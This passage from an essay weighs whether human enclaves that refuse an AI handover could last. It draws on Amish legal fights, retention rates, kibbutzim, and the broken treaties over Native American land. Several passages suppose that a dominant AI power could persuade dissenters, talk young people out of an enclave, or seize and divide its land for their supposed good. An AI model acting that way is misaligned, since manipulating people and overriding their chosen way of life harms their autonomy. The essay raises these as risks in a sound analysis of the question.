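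In Sugar Grove, Pennsylvania, the township required certain buildings to connect to a sewer through an electric pump. According to *The Amish and the Environmental State* (2026), the legal fight goes back to 2010, and Amish challenges in district court failed. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) then sued in federal court on the Amish residents' behalf. The township settled, agreeing to forgive their fines and liens, exempt their properties from the sewer connection and train its officials in the law, according to Daily Muck's *DOJ Settles Lawsuit Over Law Requiring Amish People to Electrically Connect*.

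A dispute over outhouses in Hulett, Wyoming, had a less clear outcome. Amish America's *$30,000 Daily Fines?* reported that some Amish families agreed to install toilets with sealed underground tanks and that others may have left. One father, Abe Yoder, sold his home and moved to Iowa. Amish America's *Amish Father* reports his claim that the county threatened to take his children, which the county "vehemently" denies.

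New York's Amish have lost the legal right to refuse school vaccinations. The state let parents refuse them on religious grounds from 1966 until 2019, when legislators repealed the exemption after a measles outbreak. In 2022 the state's health commissioner fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting pupils without proof of vaccination. The parents could teach their children at home, but they believe that learning in a group is vital to a child's spiritual development.

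The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against their lawsuit in March 2025. In December, the Supreme Court set that judgment aside and told the Second Circuit to reconsider in light of *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), which strengthened parents' control over their children's religious upbringing. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, the Court had never before set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions. But on 30 June 2026, in *Miller v. McDonald*, the Second Circuit ruled against them again, finding the law neutral and rejecting the parents' claim under *Yoder*.

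The Amish have asked the Supreme Court for relief a second time, only for themselves and not for everyone in the state, according to Observer Today's *Clymer Amish return to Supreme Court* (2026). By late October, the Court had not said whether it would hear them. On 3 December it turned down a Maine parent who wanted a religious exemption for his son, as *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (Totenberg and Hopz, 2026) reports. That case is separate from the Amish one, but the outcome is hardly encouraging for them. *Amish threaten mass exodus from New York over vaccine fight* (Moore, 2026) reports that some of New York's roughly 25,000 Amish are threatening to leave the state.

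### Amish users of generative AI

Some Amish have started using AI. German met the Wengerds, an Old Order family, in Holmes County, Ohio, which has the highest concentration of Amish people of any American county. Daniel Wengerd, a minister, helped his congregation decide to ban smartphones and social media but permit flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and internet access through a religious filter. He had asked a chatbot to help him write a Valentine to his wife, who noticed that it didn't sound like him.

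Lewis Wengerd, a 21-year-old who works for a concrete contractor, needed to research an excavating machine and had no computer nearby, so he called 1-800-CHATGPT on his flip phone and asked a synthetic voice. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* reports that others in the county use AI to improve emails to clients, review contracts and track production.

Marcus Yoder of the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. That would be under 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000. Most districts have probably not had to decide about AI yet, so this use does not mean that the Amish have accepted it.

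Lewis Wengerd obeyed his church's ban on smartphones but still talked to ChatGPT by telephone, an older device the church had already judged harmless. A community that wanted to keep AI out would have to make rules about whom its members talk to, which are much harder to enforce than rules about what they carry.

### Would the same conditions hold beside an outside power?

Choosing which technologies to accept might be easier in some ways after an AI handover. Hoover had to strip down an existing computer to suit his customers, and he still pleased only some of them. A well-disposed AI could design tools to each district's exact specification, such as a shared handset for one and a hospital machine for another, at almost no cost. If the outside power respected the dissenters' wishes, they might be able to choose their technology more precisely than the Amish ever could.

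But the Amish can choose because they understand the technology they are judging. Hoover knew what was in his computer because he put it together from free software that anyone can inspect. Ministers could see what cell phones were doing to families and had years to argue about it. People who refused an AI handover would have to take the outside power's word for what a device did, and new devices might arrive faster than any council could weigh them. The designers of those devices would also be able to persuade them, as the chatbot's Valentine suggests in a small and harmless way. I therefore expect that dissenters would keep the formal right to choose, but that it would become less useful each year.

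Access to markets and hospitals seems more likely to last. A civilization that can cure most diseases would lose almost nothing by treating a few million dissenters, and some of its members, or the humans living under it, might enjoy buying handmade furniture. But outsiders have their own reason to keep dealing with the Amish, since customers want their cabinets and builders want their crews. If machines did all of that work better and more cheaply, the dissenters would depend on gifts, and the givers could attach conditions or stop giving. Even ordinary trade changed the Amish when nobody meant it to, as the furniture maker found when his customers went online. Similarly, in *Lee*, Lee had to accept the common rules once he became an employer. An enclave could avoid this by producing everything it needs, but its medicine would be worse.

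One reason for optimism is that an enclave like Nick Bostrom's preserve would be tiny next to what the outside power already had. But the Amish keep their farms partly because anyone who wants one has to buy it from a willing seller. A neighbour who could simply take the land would need to want it only a little. Even an outside power with no interest in the enclave's land might interfere if something inside seemed dangerous to it. Nobody in Fillmore County or Albany was after Amish property, but officials were worried about groundwater and measles, which cross a boundary whatever the people behind it intend.

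The protection of a state is the condition least likely to carry over, and the other three depend on it. The Amish have benefited from having several governments above them that don't always agree. The federal government sued Sugar Grove township after it fined them, and the Supreme Court ruled against Wisconsin after the state prosecuted them. Someone hopeful about enclaves could reply that a group of AI civilizations might restrain one another similarly, and that an AI built to keep its promises could be more dependable than a county zoning office. It might also be less likely to reverse a commitment than New York's legislature, which ended a 53-year-old exemption by 84 votes to 61 in one chamber and 36 to 26 in the other.

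Both possibilities depend on what the AI systems are like, though, and the dissenters would have no court to turn to if they guessed wrong. The Amish are also protected by their ability to move, which no statute gives them. Abe Yoder went to Iowa, and the New York Amish can look for a state with a religious exemption. Dissenters surrounded by a single outside power could not move away from it.

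## Would the next generation stay?

An enclave could empty out within a few generations even if outside powers left it entirely alone, because the children of the people who chose it may choose differently. The Amish retention rate, the share of people raised in the community who stay as adults, is about 85 percent. Many other communities that set out to live apart have kept a much smaller share, and none of these communities, including the Amish, had neighbours who could offer an extra century of life.

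### How many have to stay

Suppose the women of an enclave have f children each on average, and a share r of those children stay. About half the children are girls, so each woman is replaced by about f × r ÷ 2 daughters who stay. The population grows if this number is above 1, shrinks if it is below 1, and holds steady when r equals 2 ÷ f, the break-even retention rate. The formula leaves out converts, children who die young, and people who leave after having children of their own.

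| Children per woman | Break-even retention | Change per generation if 85 percent stay | Change per generation if 60 percent stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 percent | × 2.55 | × 1.8 |
| 4 | 50 percent | × 1.7 | × 1.2 |
| 3 | 67 percent | × 1.28 | × 0.9 |
| 2 | 100 percent | × 0.85 | × 0.6 |
| 1.6 | Impossible without converts | × 0.68 | × 0.48 |

A community with six children per family can lose well over half of those children and survive. At two children per woman, it needs a convert to replace each person who leaves, and at 1.6, roughly the current American figure, it needs converts even if everyone stays. An enclave of two million people with two children per woman and Amish-level retention would have about 890,000 people after five generations.

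### The Amish numbers

North America had about 421,200 Amish people in June 2026, 32 percent more than in 2017, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of those children join the church as young adults. Almost none of the growth comes from converts. Researchers at Penn State found only 154 outsiders who had joined in the past 70 or 80 years.

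With six children per woman, 85 percent retention and 28 years between generations, the formula gives a doubling time of 21 years, close to Elizabethtown College's figure of about 20. The population grew more slowly in the past year, by 2.5 percent, which would double it in about 28 years, but one year's estimate is not enough to establish a trend.

Stricter Amish groups keep more of their children. In Ohio in 2005, the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish retained 97 percent, the Old Order 86 percent and the more relaxed New Order 60 percent, according to *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*. The strictest groups also tend to have the largest families. Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* reports that Matthew Conrad of the University of Connecticut analysed directories covering 37,000 Amish households and found the most children among the Swartzentruber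 Amish, one of the strictest groups. Higher retention and larger families both help strict groups grow, but the New Order would still grow at 60 percent retention if its families had five children.

The comparison can't establish that strictness itself keeps people in, because families choose their groups. Parents who dislike a strict church's rules may move to a laxer one before their children are old enough to decide, and may pass on their doubts. But strictness clearly hasn't driven the young away. The Ohio rates rose as the outside world became much richer and the gap between Amish and outside life widened. The sociologist Joseph Donnermeyer told The Washington Times (2012) that the lifestyle gap had become much bigger and that the baptism rate was probably near its ceiling.

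### What makes staying easier than leaving

Amish children usually attend Amish schools and speak a German dialect at home. They decide whether to join the church in their late teens or early twenties, because it baptises only people old enough to make the promise themselves. By then, most of the people they know are Amish. Amish people marry at about 21, and only members can marry in the church, so a young man who wants to marry an Amish woman has to join.

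Shunning makes the decision hard to reverse. Members may refuse to eat or do business with someone who was baptized and then left. Someone who never joins usually avoids this penalty and can keep seeing their family. This pressures people to settle the question once, while they are young. Family ties also discourage leaving, though more gently. In one Holmes County congregation, members were less likely to leave if they had parents or adult children in the congregation, or if they worked nearby.

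Leaving is also hard because an eighth-grade education and years of farm work or carpentry can support a good living within an Amish settlement but qualify a person for few jobs outside it. The Israeli kibbutzim, communal villages whose members shared their income equally, also discouraged higher education for many years. When they began to pay for degrees, they preferred agronomy to law.

Demanding membership rules work differently, by sorting people before they join. A commune has to stop people from enjoying its benefits without doing their share of the work. A rule against alcohol or jewellery puts off anyone who is only half interested, and people who keep it show the others that they are serious. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested this idea on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They found that religious communes with more of these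 demands lasted longer, but secular communes with more demands did not. Sosis argues that a sacred rule is hard to dispute, whereas members of a secular commune can ask what a rule is for and drop it if the answer disappoints them.

### Communes, kibbutzim and the last Shakers

Older research on communes gives dissenters reason to doubt that a shared belief in human self-government would hold their communities together as religion does for the Amish. Stephan and Stephan studied 143 communes founded between 1776 and 1900 and found that 63 percent of the religious ones survived for ten years, against 17 percent of the secular ones. In Hine's study of 17 Californian communes, the religious ones lasted 20 years on average and the secular ones 10.

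These comparisons didn't adjust for other differences between the two kinds of commune. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) did so in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, using 454 modern American communes followed from 1995 to 2000. After they adjusted for size, age and land ownership, religion had no significant direct effect on survival. Communes were more likely to survive if they were larger, older and owned their land outright. The sample came from a voluntary directory that left out Hutterite colonies and traditional monasteries, which are among the most durable religious communities, and five years is a short period. Religion may also help a commune indirectly, by helping it grow large and old. But the result gives secular dissenters some hope, and the finding about land favours a protected territory over a rented one.

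Most of these communes closed before a second generation could decide whether to stay. The kibbutzim are a much better test of whether children stay. Young immigrants, many of them socialists, founded most of them before 1948, and by 1995 there were 268 with about 120,000 members. Stanford Magazine reported that people born on a kibbutz were less zealous than their parents and more influenced by practical considerations. More than a fifth of members left between 1983 and 1995, and the educated and skilled were the most likely to leave because equal sharing cost them the most.

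The economist Ran Abramitzky used a financial crisis to study why the others stayed. From 1985, a government programme against inflation suddenly raised the real cost of kibbutz loans. Kibbutzim that happened to have borrowed at a bad time fell deep into debt, and a later regulation stopped richer kibbutzim from covering the debts of poorer ones. Kibbutzim with similar ideals therefore differed in wealth because of luck. In *The Limits of Equality* (2007), Abramitzky found that fewer people left the wealthier kibbutzim, because anyone who left gave up their house and their share of the common property. The strength of a kibbutz's socialist ideology helped predict whether it kept equal sharing, though less well than wealth did, and had no important effect on how many people left. He measured wealth after the crisis, so in some places the departures may have caused part of the poverty.

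About 50,000 people left the kibbutzim after 1985, but since 2004 more of their grown children have returned than left, an official of the movement told The Jerusalem Post. The kibbutz population rose from about 115,700 in 2001 to 155,455 by the time of The Forward's *Kibbutz Culture Changes — and Kids Come Back*. Most kibbutzim had meanwhile let members keep much of what they earned, so they got their children back by giving up the full income sharing that had set them apart.

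Only 34 kibbutzim, or 13 percent, were still communal at the end of 2024, down from 41 five years earlier, according to a survey by Getz and Goldemberg (2025) for the University of Haifa. The share was 31 percent among religious kibbutzim and 12 percent among the rest, which fits the older research on communes better than the newer research. Four of the 34 now have an arrangement in which older members still share their income while new members join on private terms. Getz and Goldemberg point out that if members can't switch between the two, nearly everyone will eventually be on private terms. An enclave could likewise survive with residents who accept what its founders refused.

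The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had no children to retain. They relied on converts and, according to Religion News Service, took in orphans and unwanted children. They numbered several thousand in the mid-nineteenth century. Dozens of people have stayed with the last community, at Sabbathday Lake in Maine, since 1978, but only two had stayed permanently before the latest arrival, according to The Christian Century. A new sister brought the community to three in 2025, according to the Boston radio station WBUR. *One of three remaining Shakers has died* (Enking, 2026) reported the death of Sister June Carpenter in November 2026, which left two.

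### When the neighbours live for centuries

The Amish use ordinary hospitals, so a young person who leaves gains a car and a wider choice of work but not a longer life. If people outside an enclave lived for three hundred years, or could learn a language in an afternoon, a young person would gain far more by leaving than any Amish teenager ever has, and no existing retention rate was measured under those conditions.

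The timing would differ too. Amish people decide whether to stay at about twenty, when many are close to marrying and death seems remote. Longer life is most attractive at sixty, or when a child falls ill. Older people who left would not reduce the number of births, so the formula would not count their loss, but the enclave would lose its teachers and grandparents. Parents who left to save a sick child would probably take their healthy children with them.

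Amish retention rose as the outside world grew more attractive, so a still wider gap might raise it again. That depends on why it rose. If young people stayed because the outside had become strange and difficult to enter, an AI civilization could remove that difficulty by giving each newcomer a house, an income and a patient tutor. Lacking marketable skills would no longer hold anyone back, because hardly anyone may have them after a handover. Shunning would be the main deterrent left, since losing one's family would still hurt.

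People who expect eternal life have less reason to be impressed by a three-hundred-year lifespan. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, whose theory Bader and colleagues summarize, argue that religious communes last because members expect their main reward after death, while members of a secular commune expect to be better off in this life and can see whether they are. People who refuse an AI handover on political grounds are like the secular members. Their children could see whether people across the border were healthier.

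Converts could make up for a good deal of this. A stable enclave of two million people with a life expectancy of 80 needs about 25,000 new members a year, by birth or by arrival. If women had two children each and 85 percent of those children stayed, about 3,750 of the new members would have to come from outside. That is about one person in two million from a world of eight billion, though the Shakers' experience suggests that many more would have to try the life for that many to stay. Recruitment depends on a large outside population that could still live an ordinary human life, so it would stop if most people outside had altered themselves or died out. An enclave also couldn't count on former members coming back, as they did to revive the kibbutzim, because people who had altered their minds and bodies might be unable to return, or unwelcome.

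### Would the insular inherit the Earth?

In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson forecasts that groups like the Amish will come to dominate the world by having more children than everyone else. He argues that fertility has been falling for about two and a half centuries and that every local recovery has been temporary. He thinks large enough subsidies for parents would raise it, but that voters don't want them. Once the world's population shrinks, he expects the economy to shrink too and innovation to slow even faster. He thinks the Amish would suffer less than others because they depend less on new technology and large markets.

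Hanson thinks high fertility is not enough by itself. A group also has to be insular, meaning it resists the influence of the surrounding culture. Whole nations have failed at this as world culture has converged, while the Amish and a few others have succeeded. His historical model is the spread of Christianity through the Roman Empire, which he attributes largely to birth rates. In *Four Culture Fixes*, he also includes the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, and writes that they and the Amish have each doubled every twenty years for over a century.

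He says all this will happen "unless we achieve human level AI soon", which is a large condition. The Amish would need about fourteen doublings to reach eight billion people, which would take more than 280 years at their usual pace and about 400 at last year's. An AI handover within this century would come long before that.

Even without AI, the trend behind the forecast may not last. After generations of large families, Quebec's Catholics went from about four children per woman in the late 1950s to about two by 1970. Hanson could reply that Quebec was never insular enough, but the same could be said afterwards of any group whose birth rate falls. He admits that some groups will assimilate, as he thinks the Mormons are doing. In *Are We A Tower of Babel?* he blames the Mormons' central organization and contrasts it with the autonomy of Amish congregations. A reader of Hanson's blog objected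 that hundreds of millions of people can't all live in small farming communities, and that moving to cities would expose them to the culture they were avoiding. The Haredim are a partial answer, since most of them live in cities and still have large families. Hanson also worries that the declining majority might force such groups to conform while they are still small.

Hanson's mechanism could still operate inside an enclave. Suppose that 100,000 of an enclave's two million founders live like the Amish and have six children per woman, that the rest have 1.6, and that both groups retain 85 percent of their children. After three generations, the Amish-like group would be nearly three-quarters of the population. Hanson expects such groups to remain wary of radical life extension and human-level AI, so they might maintain the enclave's original refusal, though its secular founders would hardly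 recognize the society. After five generations, the same group would number more than ten million. The Amish deal with growth by buying farmland elsewhere, and they founded 43 new settlements in the past year, but an enclave with a fixed border could not expand this way.

### Keeping children and letting them go

Nearly everything that raises a retention rate also makes it harder for a child to leave. In *Yoder*, the Supreme Court let Amish parents end their children's schooling after eighth grade. Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, focused on the teenagers' own views. One of them, Frieda Yoder, had testified that her own beliefs kept her out of high school, so Douglas agreed with the Court about her father. Two others had not testified, and he would not excuse their fathers until someone had asked the children what they wanted. He wrote that an Amish boy might want to be a pianist or an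 astronaut, and that the decision put the boy's future at risk, not his parents'.

Chief Justice Burger replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, and that nobody had shown they were acting against their children's wishes. He also saw no sign that young people who left the Amish would be helpless, because employers would value their reliability and capacity for work. That was a fair answer in 1972, but it would be weak in an economy that had no use for human labour, where anyone who left an enclave would depend on whatever the outside power chose to provide.

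The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave Douglas's worry a general form in a 1980 essay, *The Child's Right to an Open Future*. He argued that children have some rights they can use only as adults, such as the right to choose a religion or a career. Parents hold these rights in trust, and violate them if they close off the options before the child is old enough to choose, for example with an education that prepares the child for only one way of life.

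The philosopher Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that no upbringing leaves everything open. A child who practises the violin for four hours a day gives up other things, and a child who spends a week on each religion never learns what it is like to live by one. Defenders of Feinberg can instead ask only that children get enough education and knowledge of other ways of life to make leaving a real possibility.

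Even this modest version would be hard to apply beside an AI civilization. Some alterations might work only in early childhood or before birth, so parents who refused them would close off one future for their child, while accepting them would prevent the child from growing up as an unaltered human. Feinberg's principle favours whichever choice the child could undo later. An adult could probably accept an alteration more easily than remove one, so the principle would generally support parents in an enclave who waited, provided that waiting didn't kill the child or damage their health.

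Many liberals tolerate strict communities because members are free to leave. In her 2002 article *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny*, the feminist political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued that girls are often much less able to leave than boys. In many traditional groups, girls get less education, marry earlier, and are raised to put the wishes of others first. The people with the most reason to leave may therefore be the least able to.

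Chandran Kukathas thinks a community must not hold people by force, but it doesn't have to make leaving easy, and someone who would lose a lot by leaving is still free. William Galston also defends traditional groups but asks more of them. He thinks people must know about other ways of life, be able to judge them, and have the skills to live outside the group. Okin objected that defenders like Galston had not faced how much groups would have to change to meet such conditions, above all in how they raise girls.

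Suppose better schools and an easier exit cut a community's retention from 85 percent to 60. By the break-even formula, the community would still grow by 80 percent each generation if women had six children each, but it would shrink by 40 percent if they had two. A community with large families could therefore respect a child's right to leave and still grow, while an enclave of small families would be under constant pressure to teach its children less about the world outside. The small-family enclave is also the one most likely to consist of secular, liberal dissenters, whose principles about education would put its survival at risk.

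Somebody would also have to enforce a child's right to leave, and the obvious candidate is the outside power. It could insist on interviewing every resident at eighteen and taking out those who wanted to go. But it could probably talk most eighteen-year-olds into leaving, so the interviews would let it empty the enclave without force. A safer arrangement might use human interviewers from another enclave, and might let young people live outside for a year or two, unaltered, with a guaranteed right to return. The parents' refusal would then bind only the parents, although the enclave could fail if too many of their children left.

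## What do indigenous reservations show about land promised by a stronger power?

An enclave that kept its children could still lose its land. Native American reservations are a long and well-documented case of a stronger power promising land to weaker peoples. The tribes already lived there, and between 1850 and 1891 the United States used treaties and other agreements to move them to distant territories or confine them to small parts of their own land, according to the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Federal Law and Indian Policy Overview*. The enclaves proposed for an AI handover would differ greatly, because they would be offered to people who could also choose to live outside them.

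Having a choice would help dissenters at the start, because they could negotiate while humans still held power and would not be forced to move. It would help much less afterwards, because their hold on the land would depend on the outside power keeping its promises, as a tribe's did. In one way they would be worse off than the tribes. American law has come to treat self-government as a right the tribes always had, which the United States recognizes but did not grant. A new enclave would have only the rights the handover gave it, unless its founders stayed on land they already governed.

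### Domestic dependent nations

In the 1820s the Cherokee held territory in Georgia and three neighbouring states under treaties with the United States. They adopted a constitution in 1827. Georgia responded by annexing their land, abolishing their courts and government, and setting up a process to distribute the land to white citizens. The Cherokee asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia.

The case depended on whether the Cherokee could sue. The Constitution lets federal courts hear disputes between an American state and a foreign one. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the Cherokee were a distinct political society, able to govern themselves, but held that they were not a foreign state. He called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relation to the United States to a ward's relation to a guardian.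 He based this partly on treaties in which the tribes had accepted American protection and let the United States manage their trade. Accepting that protection had therefore weakened the Cherokee's claim to be a foreign state that could sue. Marshall also doubted that the Court could properly restrain Georgia's legislature and its physical force.

A year later the Court heard the same question in a case brought by someone who could sue. Georgia had forbidden white people to live in the Cherokee Nation without a state licence, and its courts sentenced Samuel Worcester, a missionary, to four years of hard labour for staying. This time Marshall ruled against the state. In a passage quoted in CUNY's *Case Summary Worcester v. Georgia*, he wrote that the Cherokee occupied their own territory, where the laws of Georgia "can have no force".

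Georgia ignored the ruling. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it and told the Cherokee to move west or live under Georgia's laws. In 1835 a dissident faction of Cherokees signed a removal treaty. In 1838 the Army rounded up almost all the Cherokee and marched them to what is now Oklahoma, and many died on the way.

A domestic dependent nation therefore governs itself and owes no obedience to the state around it, but it lives under the power of the federal government. At best, this status protects a tribe from its neighbours, and it offers much less protection from the federal government itself. An enclave might end up in the same position if one AI civilization promised to shield it from the others, since nobody would shield it from that civilization.

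### Nine years in the Black Hills

The Sioux obtained better terms than most tribes because they had fought well. In the Powder River War of 1866 and 1867, the Sioux leader Red Cloud resisted white settlers' incursions into land that an earlier treaty had recognized. The United States then made a peace that gave the Sioux strong promises, although they gave up the right to live permanently on large areas outside their new reservation. One historian exaggerated in 1904 by describing the peace as "conceding everything demanded by the enemy".

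In the *Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868)*, available from the National Archives, the United States set aside about half of what is now South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Sioux. It agreed that no unauthorized outsider would ever settle there or pass through, and it closed more land to the west to white settlement. No later treaty giving up any of the reservation's common land would be valid unless three-fourths of the adult men signed it.

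Other clauses were more favorable to the government. The Sioux could hunt beyond the reservation only "so long as the buffalo may range thereon" in sufficient numbers, and commercial hunters nearly wiped out the herds within about fifteen years. If the government built a road or railway across the reservation, the President would appoint three commissioners, one of them a Sioux leader, to assess the damage. Parents also had to send their children to school for an English education from the age of six to sixteen, to "insure the civilization" of the Sioux. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, by contrast, the Amish won the right to end their children's schooling after eighth grade.

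Prospectors had talked about gold in the Black Hills since the 1830s. In July 1874 Lieutenant Colonel George Armstrong Custer led almost a thousand soldiers and teamsters into the hills, and within weeks he confirmed that they held gold. *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), available on the legal site Justia, has a detailed account of what followed.

At first the Army turned prospectors away, although General Philip Sheridan, who gave the order, said he would gladly support settlement if Congress ended the Sioux title. In 1875 a government commission offered the Sioux $6 million for the hills, or $400,000 a year in rent. Their leaders knew about the minerals and would not sell for less than $70 million. That November, President Ulysses S. Grant decided that the Army should stop resisting the miners. His officers were to carry out the decision "quietly" and keep it confidential.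 The treaty had not changed, but the Army was no longer guarding the border.

In December 1875 a federal official ordered the Sioux who were hunting west of the reservation, as the treaty allowed, to report to it by the end of January or be treated as hostile. The winter was too severe for them to comply. The Army attacked, lost badly to the Sioux and Cheyenne at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, and then won. It took the weapons and horses of those who surrendered, so they depended on government rations. In August, Congress voted to end the rations unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. Another commission arrived with a finished agreement and collected the signatures of about 10 percent of the adult men. Congress enacted the agreement anyway in February 1877, nine years after the treaty.

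The Sioux could not sue until Congress passed a special law in 1920. They lost in 1942, when the Court of Claims decided that theirs was only a moral claim. They lost again in 1954 before the new Indian Claims Commission, partly because of their former lawyer's failings, but had the case reopened and won in 1974. A year later they lost on appeal because the 1942 judgment had already settled the matter, although the judges wrote that "a more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" would probably never be found in American history. In 1978 Congress allowed the claim to be heard despite the 1942 judgment, and in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled for the Sioux.

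The Court treats Congress as a trustee. Congress may exchange a tribe's land for other property if it makes a good-faith effort to give the full value. Otherwise, it has taken the land and owes compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The government pointed out that it had spent at least $43 million feeding the Sioux, but the justices replied that nobody in Congress in 1877 had regarded the rations as payment for the Black Hills. They upheld an award of $17.1 million, the value of the land in 1877, plus 5 percent annual interest, which came to roughly $88 million by 1980.

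The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* reports that the fund has passed $2 billion with further interest, and describes the Sioux as some of the poorest people in the country. The United States had promised that outsiders would never settle in the hills, but after more than fifty years of litigation it could pay cash instead of keeping that promise.

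### When Congress may break a treaty

The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache had a three-fourths clause too, in the Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867. In 1892, federal commissioners asked them to divide their reservation into family plots and sell the rest, and 456 men signed. The government's agent on the reservation, who was promised land in the agreement, certified that there were 562 adult men, which put the signatures at 81 percent. The Interior Department later found from a payment roll that there had been 639 men aged 21 or over, so the signatures fell short by 23. If men aged 18 to 20 were also counted, they fell short by 87. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains' *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* adds that some of the signatures were forged.

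The tribes told Congress that interpreters had misled them about the terms, and a council of 571 men asked Congress to reject the agreement. Congress approved an amended version in 1900 as one section of a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued. While his appeal was pending, the government opened the surplus land to settlers.

In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to look into the fraud or the signatures. It held that Congress had full power over tribal property and could override an Indian treaty by passing a law, and that courts must presume that Congress acted in good faith. The consent clause was meant to prevent Congress from acting without the tribes' agreement, but the Court rejected it because it would leave Congress unable to act "in a possible emergency" if the tribes said no. The Court said that any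 tribe with a complaint could take it to Congress.

The Sioux ruling of 1980 rejected the presumption that Congress acts in good faith, so tribes can now win compensation when the government takes treaty land without a fair attempt to pay for it. But Congress may still break a treaty, a power the Court recognized in 1903.

### Ninety million acres

*Lone Wolf* was a dispute about allotment, the policy that Congress adopted for reservations generally in the Dawes Act of 1887. The government divided a reservation's common land into plots of 40 to 160 acres and assigned them to individuals. It held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell without federal approval, and then gave the owner full title. It declared the remaining land "surplus" and opened it to outsiders.

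Indian landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, a loss slightly larger than the area of Germany. Most of the lost land had been declared surplus, according to FEMA's training page *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* says officials on many reservations counted the most productive land as surplus. By a common estimate, sales of individual plots account for about 27 million acres of the loss.

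The owners had strong reasons to sell. Miller, Shane and Snipp explain in *The Impact of United States Assimilation and Allotment Policy on American Indian Mortality* (2024) that the trust made it hard to borrow money to farm, that one person's plots might lie miles apart, and that inheritance laws made these problems worse. About 80 percent of owners had not chosen their own land. Once they had full title they also owed state taxes, and many lost their plots for not paying. The government could end the trust early for anyone it considered "competent", so their land could be sold sooner.

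Miller and his colleagues also estimated how much the policy raised mortality. They used the 1910 census to compare Native American women who had received plots at different ages, because those who received them younger had lived with the consequences for longer. They found that allotment raised child mortality by a little less than 20 percent. They then tracked the size of each age group in tribes that went through allotment between 1900 and 1910, and found that mortality among people aged 25 or under rose by about a third. This second method counts anyone missing from the later census as dead. Some of them may instead have stopped identifying themselves as Native American, though census takers were told to include people of mixed ancestry. Critics at the time, such as John Collier, who later ran the Bureau of Indian Affairs, also blamed allotment for the tribes' high death rate.

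The government presented allotment as a way to help Indians become farmers and citizens. In 1903 the Supreme Court described the loss of two million acres as "a mere change in the form of investment". An outside power that cared about the people in an enclave might break up their land for similar reasons, especially if it was sure they would be happier and healthier as individual owners.

### What the tribes have won back

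Congress ended allotment in 1934 and supported tribal governments, then reversed itself in 1953 and withdrew recognition from many tribes. Since the late 1960s federal policy has favoured self-government again, and since 1994 tribes have been able to take over many federal programmes. In the later twentieth century the Supreme Court also revived Marshall's opinion in *Worcester*, which is now the tribes' best defence against state and local governments.

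The largest recent recovery came in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020). Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man whom Oklahoma had convicted of serious crimes, argued that the state had no power to try him because the crimes took place on the Muscogee reservation. Oklahoma replied that the reservation no longer existed. The Court ruled for McGirt by five votes to four because Congress had never abolished the reservation, even though allotment had transferred much of the land to outsiders and the state had governed it for about a century. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, acknowledged that Congress could still abolish the reservation, but only by saying so clearly.

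Other courts applied the reasoning in *McGirt* to more of eastern Oklahoma. The Choctaw Nation's courts now handle far more cases, according to KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026).

The state has spent those six years trying to confine the ruling, with some success. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), the Supreme Court let states prosecute non-Indians who commit crimes against Indians on a reservation. Then Alicia Stroble, a Muscogee citizen who works for her tribe and lives on its reservation, claimed exemption from state income tax. KGOU's *Oklahoma Supreme Court rules 'McGirt' precedent doesn't apply in state income tax protest* (2025) reports that the court ruled against her six to three. The majority reasoned that her home stood on private land that the federal government did not hold in trust. Allotment turned common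 land into private land all over the reservation, so a policy that Congress abandoned in 1934 still affects the state's power to tax tribal citizens there.

On 6 April 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Stroble's appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Skips Case Over Oklahoma Tax on Tribal Citizen* (2026). Declining a case is not a ruling on its merits, but Governor Kevin Stitt announced that the justices had upheld the state court's decision and confirmed that *McGirt* does not reach civil or tax law. A precedent protecting Navajo citizens from Arizona's income tax still stands, according to Bloomberg Government's *High Court Pass on Oklahoma Tribal Tax Case Has Limited Impact*. However, about 200,000 tribal members in Oklahoma will keep paying a total of roughly $73 million a year in state tax.

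In November a federal appeals court heard the Muscogee Nation argue that it, not Tulsa's officials, has criminal jurisdiction over members of other tribes on its reservation (Pablo, 2026, *U.S. appeals court questions Tulsa DA over non-Muscogee jurisdiction*). The same round of hearings included a case on whether the Osage Nation still has a reservation (Pablo, 2026, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*). Tribes do win cases, but they have to keep returning to the stronger power's courts to find out what they own.

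### Peoples who refuse contact

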